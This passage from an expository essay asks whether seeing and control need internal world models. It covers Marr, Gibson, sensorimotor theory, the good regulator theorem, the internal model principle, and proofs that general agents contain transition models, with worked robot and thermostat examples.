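This goes too far if the program itself treats the row as a space. Suppose it treats entries 205 and 305 as neighbours, one behind the other, when it measures a gap. Then the arrangement in depth affects where the robot goes, whether or not anyone is looking at the scene.

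But a robot can often behave as if it had a layout when it has none. Suppose Robot B is 40 centimetres wide and must decide whether to drive between two chair legs that are equally far away and appear 140 pixels apart. The gap is 20 centimetres if the legs are one metre away and 60 if they are three metres away, so the right decision depends on distance. Robot B looks up the legs in its layout. A simpler robot could divide the pixel gap by the disparity and drive through if the result is above 3.3, which is the robot's width divided by the baseline. At one metre the disparity is 84 and the result is 1.7, while at three metres the disparity is 28 and the result is 5. The simpler robot makes the same decision as Robot B about every such gap without computing a distance.

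The advantage of a stored layout is its generality. Robot B can use the same record to work out how far away the legs are, whether a box would fit between them, and whether there is space to turn on the other side, whereas the simpler robot needs a separate formula for each.

Some animals seem to get by with the formulas. Marr discusses the housefly, whose flight Poggio and Werner Reichardt had analysed. When the pattern of light on its eyes expands fast enough, the fly lands, upside down if the centre of the expansion is above it. Another system turns it towards small moving patches, using only their direction and angular speed. The fly usually ends up following another fly, but sometimes a falling leaf or a distant elephant. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly had any explicit representation of the surfaces around it, though he still considered its vision information processing.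 So even the best-known advocate of inner descriptions thought an animal could see well enough to act without constructing a scene.

### Gibson and the information in light

The American psychologist James Gibson thought this was true of perception in general. He objected to treating the eye as a camera whose flat, ambiguous picture the brain has to interpret. At any place in a lit room, light arrives from all directions in a pattern that depends on the surfaces it comes from. Gibson called this pattern the ambient optic array. When an observer moves, the array changes in ways that also depend on the surfaces, and Gibson thought an animal perceives its surroundings by picking up this information directly. According to *Gibson's Ecological View of Psychology*, he arrived at this idea partly by considering how pilots land, since the flow of the ground across their view helps them find the landing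 point and judge height and speed.

The time left before a collision is a good example of how much a moving observer can get from the light. Suppose a robot approaches a table at half a metre per second from four metres away. If the table is 0.8 metres wide and f is again 700 pixels, its image is 140 pixels wide and growing by 17.5 pixels per second. Dividing the width by the rate of growth gives 8 seconds, which is exactly how long the robot has. The robot doesn't need to know the table's size or distance, or even its own speed. It can brake when the number gets small. (People who run to catch a ball may use a comparable shortcut.)

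Gibson also applied his approach to things that are partly or wholly out of sight. In *A Further Note on Occlusion*, he tries to describe hiding in terms of the light that reaches a point of observation, where nearer opaque surfaces cover farther ones. Covered parts come into view when the observer moves and go out of view again when the observer moves back. Gibson concluded that people can perceive a hidden surface, whereas others would say they remember or infer it.

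Marr agreed that the changing light contains the information but thought Gibson had vastly underestimated how hard it is to extract. Gibson wrote that the rigidity of a moving object "is specified" in the optic array, and Marr replied, "Yes, to be sure, but how?" The sixteen pairings of four dots illustrate the difficulty. Marr's reply is a strong argument against the view that perception is simple, but a weaker one for an inner scene. Extracting information takes computation, but the computation need not end in a stored layout, as the braking robot shows by dividing one number by another.

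*How direct is visual perception?* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1981) bases its objection to Gibson on the philosophy of science. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues, who defend Gibson against Fodor and Pylyshyn, report that both sides agree that if light specified, by law, what an animal can do with the things around it, the animal could perceive those possibilities directly. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubt that such laws exist, while Turvey and colleagues argue that they do.

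Through a single motionless lens, stripes three centimetres apart on a wall three metres away look the same as stripes four centimetres apart on a wall four metres away, because both repeat every 7 pixels in the image. If the lens moves a metre closer, the spacing grows to 10.5 pixels for the nearer wall and 9.3 for the farther one, so movement distinguishes the two walls. But this works only because walls don't stretch. The braking robot would stop unnecessarily for a stationary balloon that someone was inflating. A follower of Gibson can answer that walls in an animal's normal surroundings don't stretch, so the pattern of light is a reliable guide there. That seems right, though the rule then depends on an assumption about the world, just as Marr and Poggio's matching does. The difference is that the animal doesn't have to store the assumption or a scene.

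Favela and Chemero, who follow Gibson, argue that illusions stop being a problem for direct perception once one looks at how a creature acts on the opportunities its surroundings offer. This works quite well for the braking robot's error, because the robot contains no false distance and has only stopped too early. It works less well for Robot B with the striped wallpaper, which steers by a stored distance to the wall that is a metre too long.

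### Seeing as knowing how the input will change

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, also deny that seeing consists in having an inner picture. They accept that the brain has maps that contain visual information, but argue that activity in such a map does not explain why anyone has the experience of seeing. They propose that seeing is a way of exploring, and that a creature sees when it uses its practical knowledge of how its sensory input changes as it moves.

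O'Regan and Noë give the example of a missile that follows an aeroplane by camera. If the missile turns left, the plane's image shifts to the right, and if the missile slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system is tuned to these regularities, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. Another example is a straight line. If the eye moves along a very long line, the same receptors stay stimulated, and if it moves off the line, the pattern changes. This holds even if the nerve fibres from the eye are scrambled. A brain could therefore distinguish straight lines from curves by what happens when the eye moves, without forming a straight image.

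On this account, the brain does not need a three-dimensional copy of the room because the room is still there to look at and serves as an "outside memory". People feel that they see a whole scene in detail because they can get any detail they want by moving their eyes, just as a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever someone checks.

In the terms used for the robots, this view rejects the rich state estimate and puts something much like a transition model in its place. Knowing how the image will shift if the eye turns left amounts to knowing

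p(next input | present input, movement).

It would be strange to cite O'Regan and Noë as showing that perception needs no model at all, but they do stress that the mastery they describe is practical. They quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote that a person looking at a thimble is ready to anticipate how it will look from closer up, "though he need not actually anticipate". A missile could have that kind of mastery without predicting anything, by following a fixed rule that suits the regularities, such as "turn towards the side to which the image drifts". Their account leaves open whether a perceiver makes predictions or only follows rules of this kind.

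Dreams seem to be a counterexample, since people seem to see things with their eyes shut. O'Regan and Noë reply that an experience can be like a picture without a picture in the brain, and that details in dreams are unstable, such as writing that changes each time the dreamer looks at it. They suggest that the visual system can't keep a scene steady without the world to refer to. This is a reasonable explanation of why dreams are unstable, but a brain that produces even an unsteady scene without visual input must be getting the content from within itself.

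People can also see without moving their eyes. In experiments by Mary Potter, observers picked out a target from a series of pictures that changed every 125 milliseconds, too fast for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë answer that observers may recognise familiar things from a few telltale features. When O'Regan and Tatjana Nazir taught people to distinguish three unfamiliar symbols that vanished as soon as the eyes moved, learning took hundreds of trials and often failed to carry over to a position half a degree away. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single steady look gives the brain a description of shape that it can use at any position, but it does not rule out that people build such a description when their eyes move freely.

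A blog post, *Intelligence and the World*, quotes a different reply to Noë, by Arnold Trehub. Trehub argues that people have no sense organ that detects three-dimensional space, so the brain must have innate machinery that represents it. Robot B also lacks such a sensor, since none of its pixels registers distance. But the braking robot responds correctly to an approaching table without representing space, so Trehub's conclusion needs another premise. He supplies one by appealing to people's conscious experience of a coherent space around them, which makes the argument about consciousness rather than what it takes to act.

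It is also hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. O'Regan and Noë describe their proposal as a general framework that no experiment can directly verify, but Blackmore (2001), in *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, suggests experiments that might test it.

### Four questions to ask of a system

Whether Robot B has a model may have no single answer, but an engineer can get definite answers to some narrower questions.

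One could test whether the system keeps surfaces that are out of sight by sliding a screen in front of a chair and checking whether the chair stays in the system's memory and affects its route. If it does, the system shares information with something its sensors are not registering, and it satisfies the structural definition for the hidden part of the room as well as the visible part. This is still only a state estimate. Robot B fails even this test, because the cells behind an obstacle stay at 0.5 and it discards the grid when it moves.

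One test is whether the system can predict what it would sense from a new place. The table leg is 1.2 metres ahead of the robot and 0.24 metres to its left. After the robot moves half a metre forward, the leg will be 0.7 metres ahead, and its image will have moved from 140 to 240 pixels left of centre. Predicting the leg's new position requires a rule for the robot's own movement. Predicting the image also requires what Zhu calls an observation model, which gives the probable sensor readings for each state of the world. Robot C has the movement rule and applies it before setting off. A system that does this satisfies Grush's offline condition and Thobani's requirement that predictions be able to guide action, and it has the kind of working model that Craik described.

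Robot C, as described, cannot predict changes that it does not cause. It can predict how its own moves will change the layout, but it would plan a route straight through the place where a rolling ball is about to be. Kelvin's tide predictor, by contrast, forecasts only changes that it does not cause. Both contain transition models, but the models cover different kinds of change.

Another question is whether the system uses the layout or goes back to the image. Robot B meets this condition of use because changing its stored layout alone would change its route. The robot that divides pixels by disparity has no layout to change. Use matters for the other three questions too, because even a perfect record of hidden furniture, if nothing reads it, is unused information like a tree's rings. The same question applies to the depth information that researchers have found inside image generators.

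A system can store little about a scene and still predict part of it, as the robot "trackers" in Kuipers, in *Consciousness* (2005), show. A pair of colour cameras can produce over 440 megabits of data per second, far more than a robot can reason about, so Kuipers proposes small processes that each follow one thing, such as a walking person, through the stream of images. A tracker doesn't need to store details like the colour of the person's coat, because the robot can sample the current image at the place the tracker points to. If the person walks behind a pillar, the tracker predicts where they will be and tries to find them again. The tracker therefore combines O'Regan and Noë's outside memory with a modest transition model.

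| System | Keeps hidden surfaces | Predicts what it would find from a new place | Predicts changes it does not cause | Acts on a stored layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housefly, as Marr describes it | No | No | No | No |
| Braking robot | No | No | Only the time to contact | No |
| Robot B | No | No | No | Yes |
| Robot B with a grid that it keeps | Yes | Only by updating the grid after a move | No | Yes |
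| Kuipers's tracker | Its target, for a while | No | Yes, the target's position | Mostly no |
| Robot C | Yes, while it plans | Yes | No | Yes |

Robot B's single "yes" meets the structural definition and the condition of use, so by that standard scene reconstruction already gives a system a model. Other definitions also require the system to run the model or make predictions, which reconstruction alone doesn't do. The missing step can be as small as one subtraction per distance. Before it moves, a robot driving straight ahead through a room where nothing else moves could subtract the distance it is about to travel from every forward distance in the layout.

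## Proofs that a good controller must be or have a model

The thermostat and Robot B manage some tasks without a transition model, but these examples don't show whether harder tasks require one. Several people have looked for a general proof that any good enough controller must be or have a model of what it controls. The mathematics is mostly sound, but each proof uses a different definition of a model, and some of the definitions are very weak.

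### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt at a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Designers of complicated controllers often began by modeling the system to be controlled, but they considered this only one of several methods. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a model is necessary.

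In their set-up, disturbances D affect a system whose state is S, and the regulator gives a response R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. D includes the wind, the light and the angle at which the bird appears, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. The proof leaves out D and assumes that R can depend directly on S and that a fixed rule determines Z from S and R.

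Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. The entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

is the same measure of uncertainty that appears in the definition of mutual information. It is zero when the outcome is always the same.

For example, suppose S, R and Z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and Z = S − R modulo 3, which means adding 3 whenever the difference is negative. The table gives Z for each combination of S and R.

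| | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose S is 0, 1 or 2, each a third of the time. A regulator chooses R = 1 when S = 1 and R = 2 when S = 2, so Z is 0 in both cases. When S = 0, it tosses a fair coin to choose between R = 0, which gives Z = 0, and R = 1, which gives Z = 2. Z is then 0 five-sixths of the time and 2 one-sixth of the time, and its entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose R = 0 when S = 0, Z would always be 0 and its entropy would be zero.

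The general proof makes the same change to any regulator that lets the outcome vary for a given S. Call two such outcomes a and b, and let a be at least as likely overall as b. Moving a probability δ from b to a changes the entropy at the rate

log₂ [(p(b) − δ) / (p(a) + δ)],

which is negative, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each value of S.

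The regulator may still vary its response to a given S if several responses lead to the same outcome. If the table had a fourth response, R = 3, it would have the same effect as R = 0, because 3 is 0 modulo 3. A regulator that chose between 0 and 3 by coin toss whenever S = 0 would still keep the entropy of the outcome at zero. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Choosing one of the equivalent responses for each S removes it and makes the response a deterministic function, R = h(S).

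The theorem shows that at least one of the best possible regulators is a deterministic function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "seen through a mapping". They concluded that designers could build models without fear of wasting their time, and that the brain "must" model its environment.

### Why the title claims too much

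The coin-tossing regulator is optimal but is not a function of S, so "every" in the title is too strong. Conant and Ashby partly concede this by allowing for needlessly complex exceptions. A more serious problem is that a function of S can be constant, giving the same output for every value of S.

Thobani illustrates this with a golfer. S is the position of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, which can be anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees, and the ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole at any of these angles. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator of the simplest kind. Its angle is a deterministic function of the hole's position, since a constant function is still a function. But the angle and the position share no information, so the putter doesn't have a model even under the information definition, under which a thermometer has one.

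The regulator R = S in the table matches the system one to one simply by passing on its input, S. It contains nothing about the subtraction that turns S and R into Z, so it could not be used to work out what would happen if it responded to S = 0 with R = 2. It has at most a state estimate, and the theorem never requires it to have a transition model.

Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because it rewards a constant outcome even when that outcome is bad. R = S keeps Z at 0, but two other regulators keep it at 1 and at 2, and they count as equally good. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit. This problem is easier to repair. If only Z = 0 is acceptable and the regulator can always achieve it, one can still choose a single successful response for each S, which again makes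 the response a function of S.

An ordinary thermostat barely fits the proof's set-up, because it responds to the room's temperature, which is the outcome, while R responds to S before there is an outcome. Conant and Ashby thought such devices primitive, since an error has to occur before the device can correct it. They contrast two mechanisms in a cow. In one, part of the brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. In the other, the skin detects icy air and the nervous system responds early, so the brain's temperature rises without falling first. Their paper is mainly about this second kind of regulation.

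In the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader objects that the set-up leaves out time, and the post's writer answers that S could be an initial state and Z a final one. For a thermostat, S could be the temperature now and Z the temperature a few minutes later. But the thermostat's "model" would be only the undisputed fact that its switch depends on the temperature. The reader then objects that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling or learning anything, and so lies outside the theorem. The writer replies that the set-up is a toy model and was never meant for building better thermostats.

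### When limited memory forces a model

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) tries to repair the result in two steps. The first step gives the regulator some data X instead of the true state S, and measures success by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. An optimal regulator that doesn't vary its response needlessly then responds the same way to any two pieces of data that imply the same probabilities for S. It behaves as if it calculated those probabilities from the data and based its response only on them.

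*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a similar result for entropy, and stresses that such results concern only behaviour. A regulator could look up its responses in a list and never calculate a probability. Box 1 and Box 2 likewise gave identical outputs, although only Box 1 had a separate term for the heater's effect.

Wentworth's second step does constrain the regulator's internal structure. The regulator receives data X, keeps only a summary M, then receives more data Y and bases its response on M and Y. Y can change which problem the regulator has to solve.

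In a simple example, a controller reads a hall's diary in the morning and decides at noon whether to start cooling the hall for an evening party. A party in an uncooled hall costs £100 in refunds. The probability of a party is 90% if the diary entry is "booked" or "deposit paid", 60% if it is "provisional", and 20% if the page is blank. Cooling is worthwhile if it costs less than £100 times the probability of a party.

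If cooling always costs £50, the controller should cool the hall after any entry and do nothing after a blank page, so one bit of memory is enough. But if the price is sometimes £40 and sometimes £75, and the controller learns it only at noon, the memory has to distinguish three probabilities. At 90% the controller should cool at either price, at 60% only at the lower one, and at 20% at neither. Remembering whether the entry was "booked" or "deposit paid" would be wasteful, because the difference never affects the decision. The smallest sufficient memory therefore has exactly one state for each probability.

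Wentworth proves in general that the smallest memory that still permits optimal behaviour corresponds one to one with the probability distribution over S given X, provided that for any two different distributions over S, the best response differs for some value of Y. The controller can encode these distributions in any way, such as 0, 1 and 2, so nothing in its memory has to look like a probability.

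This is a much better argument for an inner model than the original theorem, because the stored summary carries information about S and the regulator has to use it. But the argument depends on memory being limited. With unlimited memory, the controller could keep the whole diary entry, which contains the information but also an irrelevant detail. The proof also assumes exactly optimal decisions and gives no estimate of how much a slightly worse controller could leave out. The summary is an estimate of the state with its uncertainty attached, and Wentworth's result does not require the regulator to contain a rule for what follows from each action. Jonathan Richens and colleagues try to recover that kind of model from agents that can reach many goals.

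### The internal model principle

*Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* points out that the original theorem treats the environment as a series of independent random draws. The internal model principle, a result from control theory, instead deals with an environment that changes according to a rule. Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published a version in 1976, and Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) gives a more general one that uses only sets and functions.

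Engineers had a practical reason to want such a result. According to Wonham, they knew by the 1930s that feedback alone could make the final error small only with a high gain. The proportional heater behaved this way. A controller that also contains a generator for the right kind of signal can remove the error completely at a moderate gain.

For example, suppose a room has a unit that can both heat and cool, and a draught that repeats every four hours. The draught changes the temperature by 0, −2, 0 and then +2 degrees in successive hours, so the unit must produce changes of 0, +2, 0 and −2 to cancel it. Once the temperature is exactly right, the sensor registers no error, so the controller has to step through the cycle without guidance from the sensor. It needs four internal states, although it has only three different outputs, because an output of 0 must be followed by +2 at one point in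 the cycle and by −2 at another.

Wonham divides the whole arrangement into an outside source of signals (here the draught), a controller, and the thing controlled (the room). The theorem has four assumptions:

1. *Internal stability*: from any starting point, the controller and the room settle into a pattern in which the state of the outside source determines theirs.
2. *Perfect regulation*: in that pattern, the error is zero.
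3. *Error feedback*: while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. *Detectability*: in that pattern, the full sequence of controller states is enough to work out the outside state at the start.

Write γ(e) for the controller state that accompanies the outside state e. The conclusion is that γ is injective, meaning that two different outside states never have the same controller state. The controller's own rule of change also matches the outside one:

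α_C(γ(e)) = γ(α_E(e)),

where α_E gives the next outside state and α_C the next controller state. Starting from e, one can let the draught change and then find the matching controller state, or find the matching controller state and let the controller change. The result is the same.

Injectivity follows from error feedback and detectability. If two outside states had the same controller state, error feedback would make the controller go through the same sequence of states from then on in both cases. But detectability requires different outside states to lead to different sequences.

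Wonham also argues that a controller must have both error feedback and an internal model if regulation stays perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the source, the controller and the thing controlled. Under that condition, error feedback need not be a separate assumption.

In the four-hour example, the controller has a small transition model of the draught. In simpler cases the model contains very little. Wonham's familiar example is a controller that keeps a running total of past errors. Different constant draughts have different totals, and both the draught and the total stay the same from one moment to the next, so the conclusion holds. But the model includes only one fact about draughts, which is that they don't change.

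Many working controllers fall outside the theorem. If the acceptable range for a room is 20 to 21 degrees, a thermostat that switches at those temperatures may keep the room within that range all evening, but its sensor still operates the switch, so it doesn't meet the theorem's error feedback condition. Wonham writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence", and he leaves learning and adaptation open.

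The assumptions may also already contain the conclusion. When a reader raised this objection to *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language account of the proof, the writer replied that it "sounds about right" and that the interesting question is whether real controllers satisfy the assumptions. Detectability in particular is easy to satisfy by relabelling, because two outside states can be treated as one if the difference between them never affects the controller. In some systems this leaves only one outside state and one controller state, which match trivially. The theorem therefore guarantees a model of only those differences that already affect what the controller does.

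### A spring and a rock

Thobani accepts the proof but denies that its conclusion describes a model, and offers two counterexamples. The first is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The ground is the outside source, the frame is the thing controlled, and the spring is the controller. Regulation counts as perfect when the frame is level. Thobani stipulates that the change in the ground's height halves at each step, and becomes zero one step after it falls below 0.1. If the ground starts at 10 and first rises by 0.4, its heights are 10, 10.4, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.75, where it stays.

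The spring's length depends on the force on it, and so on the height of the ground. Different heights give different lengths, so the mapping from height to length is injective, and Thobani argues that the four assumptions also hold. But the spring doesn't use its length to predict the ground's height, and it can't run offline, because its length carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it.

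The spring arguably isn't regulating anything. The frame ends up level because the ground does, and it would with a rigid fork too, so the bicycle is a poor example of a *good controller*. But it is still a fair counterexample to the definition of a model, because the definition requires only a matching rule of change and an injective mapping, and the spring has both.

An obvious repair is to require that the outside source not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach. Waves arrive at regular intervals and alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. No later wave moves it. The rock also contains a clock, which is a regular pattern of radioactive emission.

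The rock's location and its clock together determine the height of every later wave. A high wave corresponds to a rock on the beach at an even-numbered time or on the seabed at an odd-numbered time, and a low wave corresponds to the other two combinations. Grouped this way, the rock's states change by the same rule as the waves. The rock therefore satisfies the strengthened definition, although it obviously has no model of the sea.

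Thobani gives two reasons for saying so. The first is that a person could not use the rock to predict waves, because sorting the clock's endless states into two groups would take an infinite list. This argument works for an outside source with a complicated history, but not for alternating waves. The two groups are then the even-numbered and odd-numbered states, so a person who could count the clock's states could forecast the waves quite well. The second and better reason is that the rock itself does nothing with the correspondence.

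This is why Thobani requires predictions that an agent can use, which means the match between model and target must help explain the agent's success. The rock and the spring fail this test. The controller with the four-hour cycle arguably passes, since its inner state specifies what the draught will require next and the controller acts on it. So some systems covered by the internal model principle have models in the stricter sense, but the principle can't show this, because it also implies that the rock has a model.

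People cite the theorems for much more than they prove. Thobani quotes a psychology paper that cites Conant and Ashby as proof that the brain must "build and use a model" of its environment. In that paper, a model is something that can simulate possible futures, but neither theorem mentions simulation.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues accept that many successful devices seem to have no model, but they prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having one.

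In their framework, an agent and an environment change deterministically in discrete steps. At each step, the agent's state determines an action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. The *good set* contains every acceptable combination of agent state and environment state. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the combined system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

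For example, a thermostat's heater raises the temperature one degree per step when on, and the room cools one degree per step when the heater is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "medium" at 20, and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches on after "cold", switches off after "warm", and otherwise stays as it is. Let the good set contain all combinations with a temperature from 19 to 21.

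If the thermostat is on at 19, the temperature rises to 20 and then 21, the thermostat switches off, and the temperature falls to 20 and then 19, where the cycle starts again. The regulating set has four members: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. The observer assigns beliefs to each state from the temperatures that occur with it, so the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20 when it is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off.

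These beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the temperature is 19 or 20 and that the heater is on can infer that the temperature will next be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reports "warm", the temperature must be 21. The thermostat switches off and now believes "20 or 21", which is less precise but consistent with that inference. If the sensor reports "medium", the temperature must be 20, and the thermostat stays on with the belief "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of precision as a kind of forgetting. They call an assignment of beliefs to states a *consistent belief map* if the beliefs change consistently in this sense for every state and reading.

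Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent keeps the combined system in the good set, from some starting point, exactly when this way of assigning beliefs is consistent and the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. The proof mostly translates one description into the other. A set that the system never leaves becomes a set of beliefs that update consistently, and if that set lies inside the good set, they include the belief that the goal is satisfied. The theorem needs none of the special assumptions of the internal model principle, although the researchers say that extending it to random systems is not straightforward. It also applies to an organism that regulates its own body, and the attributed model is still of the organism's surroundings.

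But the model attributed to the thermostat includes the rule that the heater adds a degree per step, and no part of the thermostat contains that rule. The observer supplied it when working out what a reasonable person would infer. The attributed beliefs also depend on what the observer counts as success. If temperatures from 18 to 22 are acceptable, there is a larger regulating set, and the observer can say that the same thermostat, when on, believes only that the temperature is between 18 and 21.

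Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and they connect their approach with Daniel Dennett's account of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. But they also say that the choice is not arbitrary. A thermostat wired backwards, which switches on when warm and off when cold, has no regulating set in this room for any observer to find. So the interpretation depends on the fact that the device works, which was never in dispute.

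The interpretation adds little else, as connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner shows. At 20 degrees with the switch on, the attributed model allows the next reading to be "medium" or "warm", but the reading is "cold". A person with that model would suspect that something was wrong, whereas the thermostat keeps the switch on. The definition permits this because it places no condition on beliefs after a reading that the model rules out.

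Virgo and colleagues argue that apparent counterexamples do have models, but trivial ones. A doorstop has one state and keeps a door open, so an observer can assign it the permanent belief that the door and its surroundings are in the regulating set. The attributed model may be as complicated as the building, but the belief never changes. At the other extreme, a detective eliminating suspects has beliefs that change with each clue and affect where the detective looks next. Because the theorem covers both cases, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

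### Being a model and having one

Virgo and colleagues say their result is about *having* a model, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator *is* one. They take the terms from Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris. A system is a model of something if its states or behaviour mirror that thing, and has a model if its states encode expectations about it. The golf putter shows how little being a model can require, and Robot C's stored layout is a clear case of having one. The distinction is not sharp, and Virgo and colleagues admit that their own result might belong under "being a model", because the observer does the encoding.

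The distinction matters for the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory holds that living things persist by avoiding states that would be surprising for their kind. Some of its supporters draw on Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Thobani reports that Maxwell Ramstead, Michael Kirchhoff and Friston interpret the theorem to mean that the model lies in the controller's dynamics, including its actions over time. On that reading, Robot A's habit of turning away from the nearer obstacle could be part of a model of the room, even though the robot stores nothing.

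Thobani objects that this may be too weak to distinguish organisms from springs and rocks. It also loses one of the main reasons for wanting an internal model, which is that it lets an organism consider an action without performing it. If the model consists partly of the organism's actions, the organism can't consult it before acting.

Virgo and colleagues suggest a reply, although they don't know whether their theorem has a precise connection with the free energy principle. Their models "arise from the dynamics rather than being invoked to explain them". Someone who uses "model" in this way is describing how an organism and its surroundings fit together. They can accept that a doorstop has a model too, because the interesting question is how much the attributed beliefs change with what happens. This position is consistent, but it gives up Craik's explanation of intelligent behaviour, since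 an organism can fit its surroundings without anything inside it trying out alternatives. It also needs a measure of how trivial a model is, which Virgo and colleagues leave for later work.

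## Proofs about agents that can reach many goals

The proofs about regulators cover what a system with one goal, such as a thermostat, needs to reach it well. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead consider an agent that can reach many goals in the same surroundings. They prove that an observer who gives such an agent a series of goals and sees only its first action for each can work out roughly what follows from each action in each state. They conclude that the agent must have learned a transition model, and that Brooks's approach of doing without one cannot lead to general agents. Their claim is bolder than Wentworth's, whose result requires only a state estimate.

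### Goals and competence

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always knows the current one. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal has several of these as sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, a good robot looks for the engineer.

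Richens and colleagues define competence by comparison with the best possible agent. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

p(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × p(the best possible agent succeeds).

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible maintenance robot would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes the same action when given the same history and goal.

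### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a delivery robot gets over a raised door sill on 70% of its attempts and otherwise rolls back. An observer who doesn't know this figure can recover it by giving the robot a goal with two incompatible alternatives:

- press the left button, then try the sill ten times and get over it *at most* k times
- press the right button, then try the sill ten times and get over it *more than* k times.

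The buttons do nothing except show which alternative the robot is pursuing. Both alternatives require the same ten attempts, so the robot cannot improve its chances by driving differently. It can only choose the likelier outcome. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
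| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best possible robot presses the right button up to k = 6 and the left button from k = 7. The observer raises k one step at a time until the robot switches at k = 7, then subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of attempts, 10. This gives 0.65, close to the true 0.7. The process takes at most ten questions, and the robot never has to attempt the sill. The observer can recover the whole transition model by doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state.

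A less competent robot yields a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may pursue an alternative that is only half as likely as the other, so it could switch at k = 6, 7 or 8. The estimate could then be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

### How accurate the estimate is

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for driving at the sill and one for the required result. With the button press, ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For a true probability P and an agent that is competent up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

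√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth n = 11 (5 attempts), 0.07 at n = 101 (50 attempts) and 0.02 at n = 1001 (500 attempts). Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound is still 0.07 at n = 1001.

For rare events, however, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the bound is about 0.015, so a competent agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible.

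Richens and colleagues also prove that no such method exists for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Even if an agent always makes the best possible choice for reaching one of a set of states at the next step, its choices do not limit any single transition probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

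We can still use such an agent's choices to rank its actions by how likely they are to work. If the delivery robot has to be over the sill at the next step and approaches it fast, a fast approach is at least as likely to work as a slow one. But we can't work out the two probabilities from that choice, since they could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. A thermostat and Robot A also act from moment to moment, so these theorems are compatible with the view that neither has a transition model.

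### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The algorithm estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using goals whose maximum depth ranged from 10 to 600. The table gives the average error of these estimates.

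| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 100 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of 100, longer goals barely improve the estimates, whereas more training improves them a lot, so the remaining error probably comes mostly from the agents' limited experience. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps provide about 100 observations of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the error in the table.

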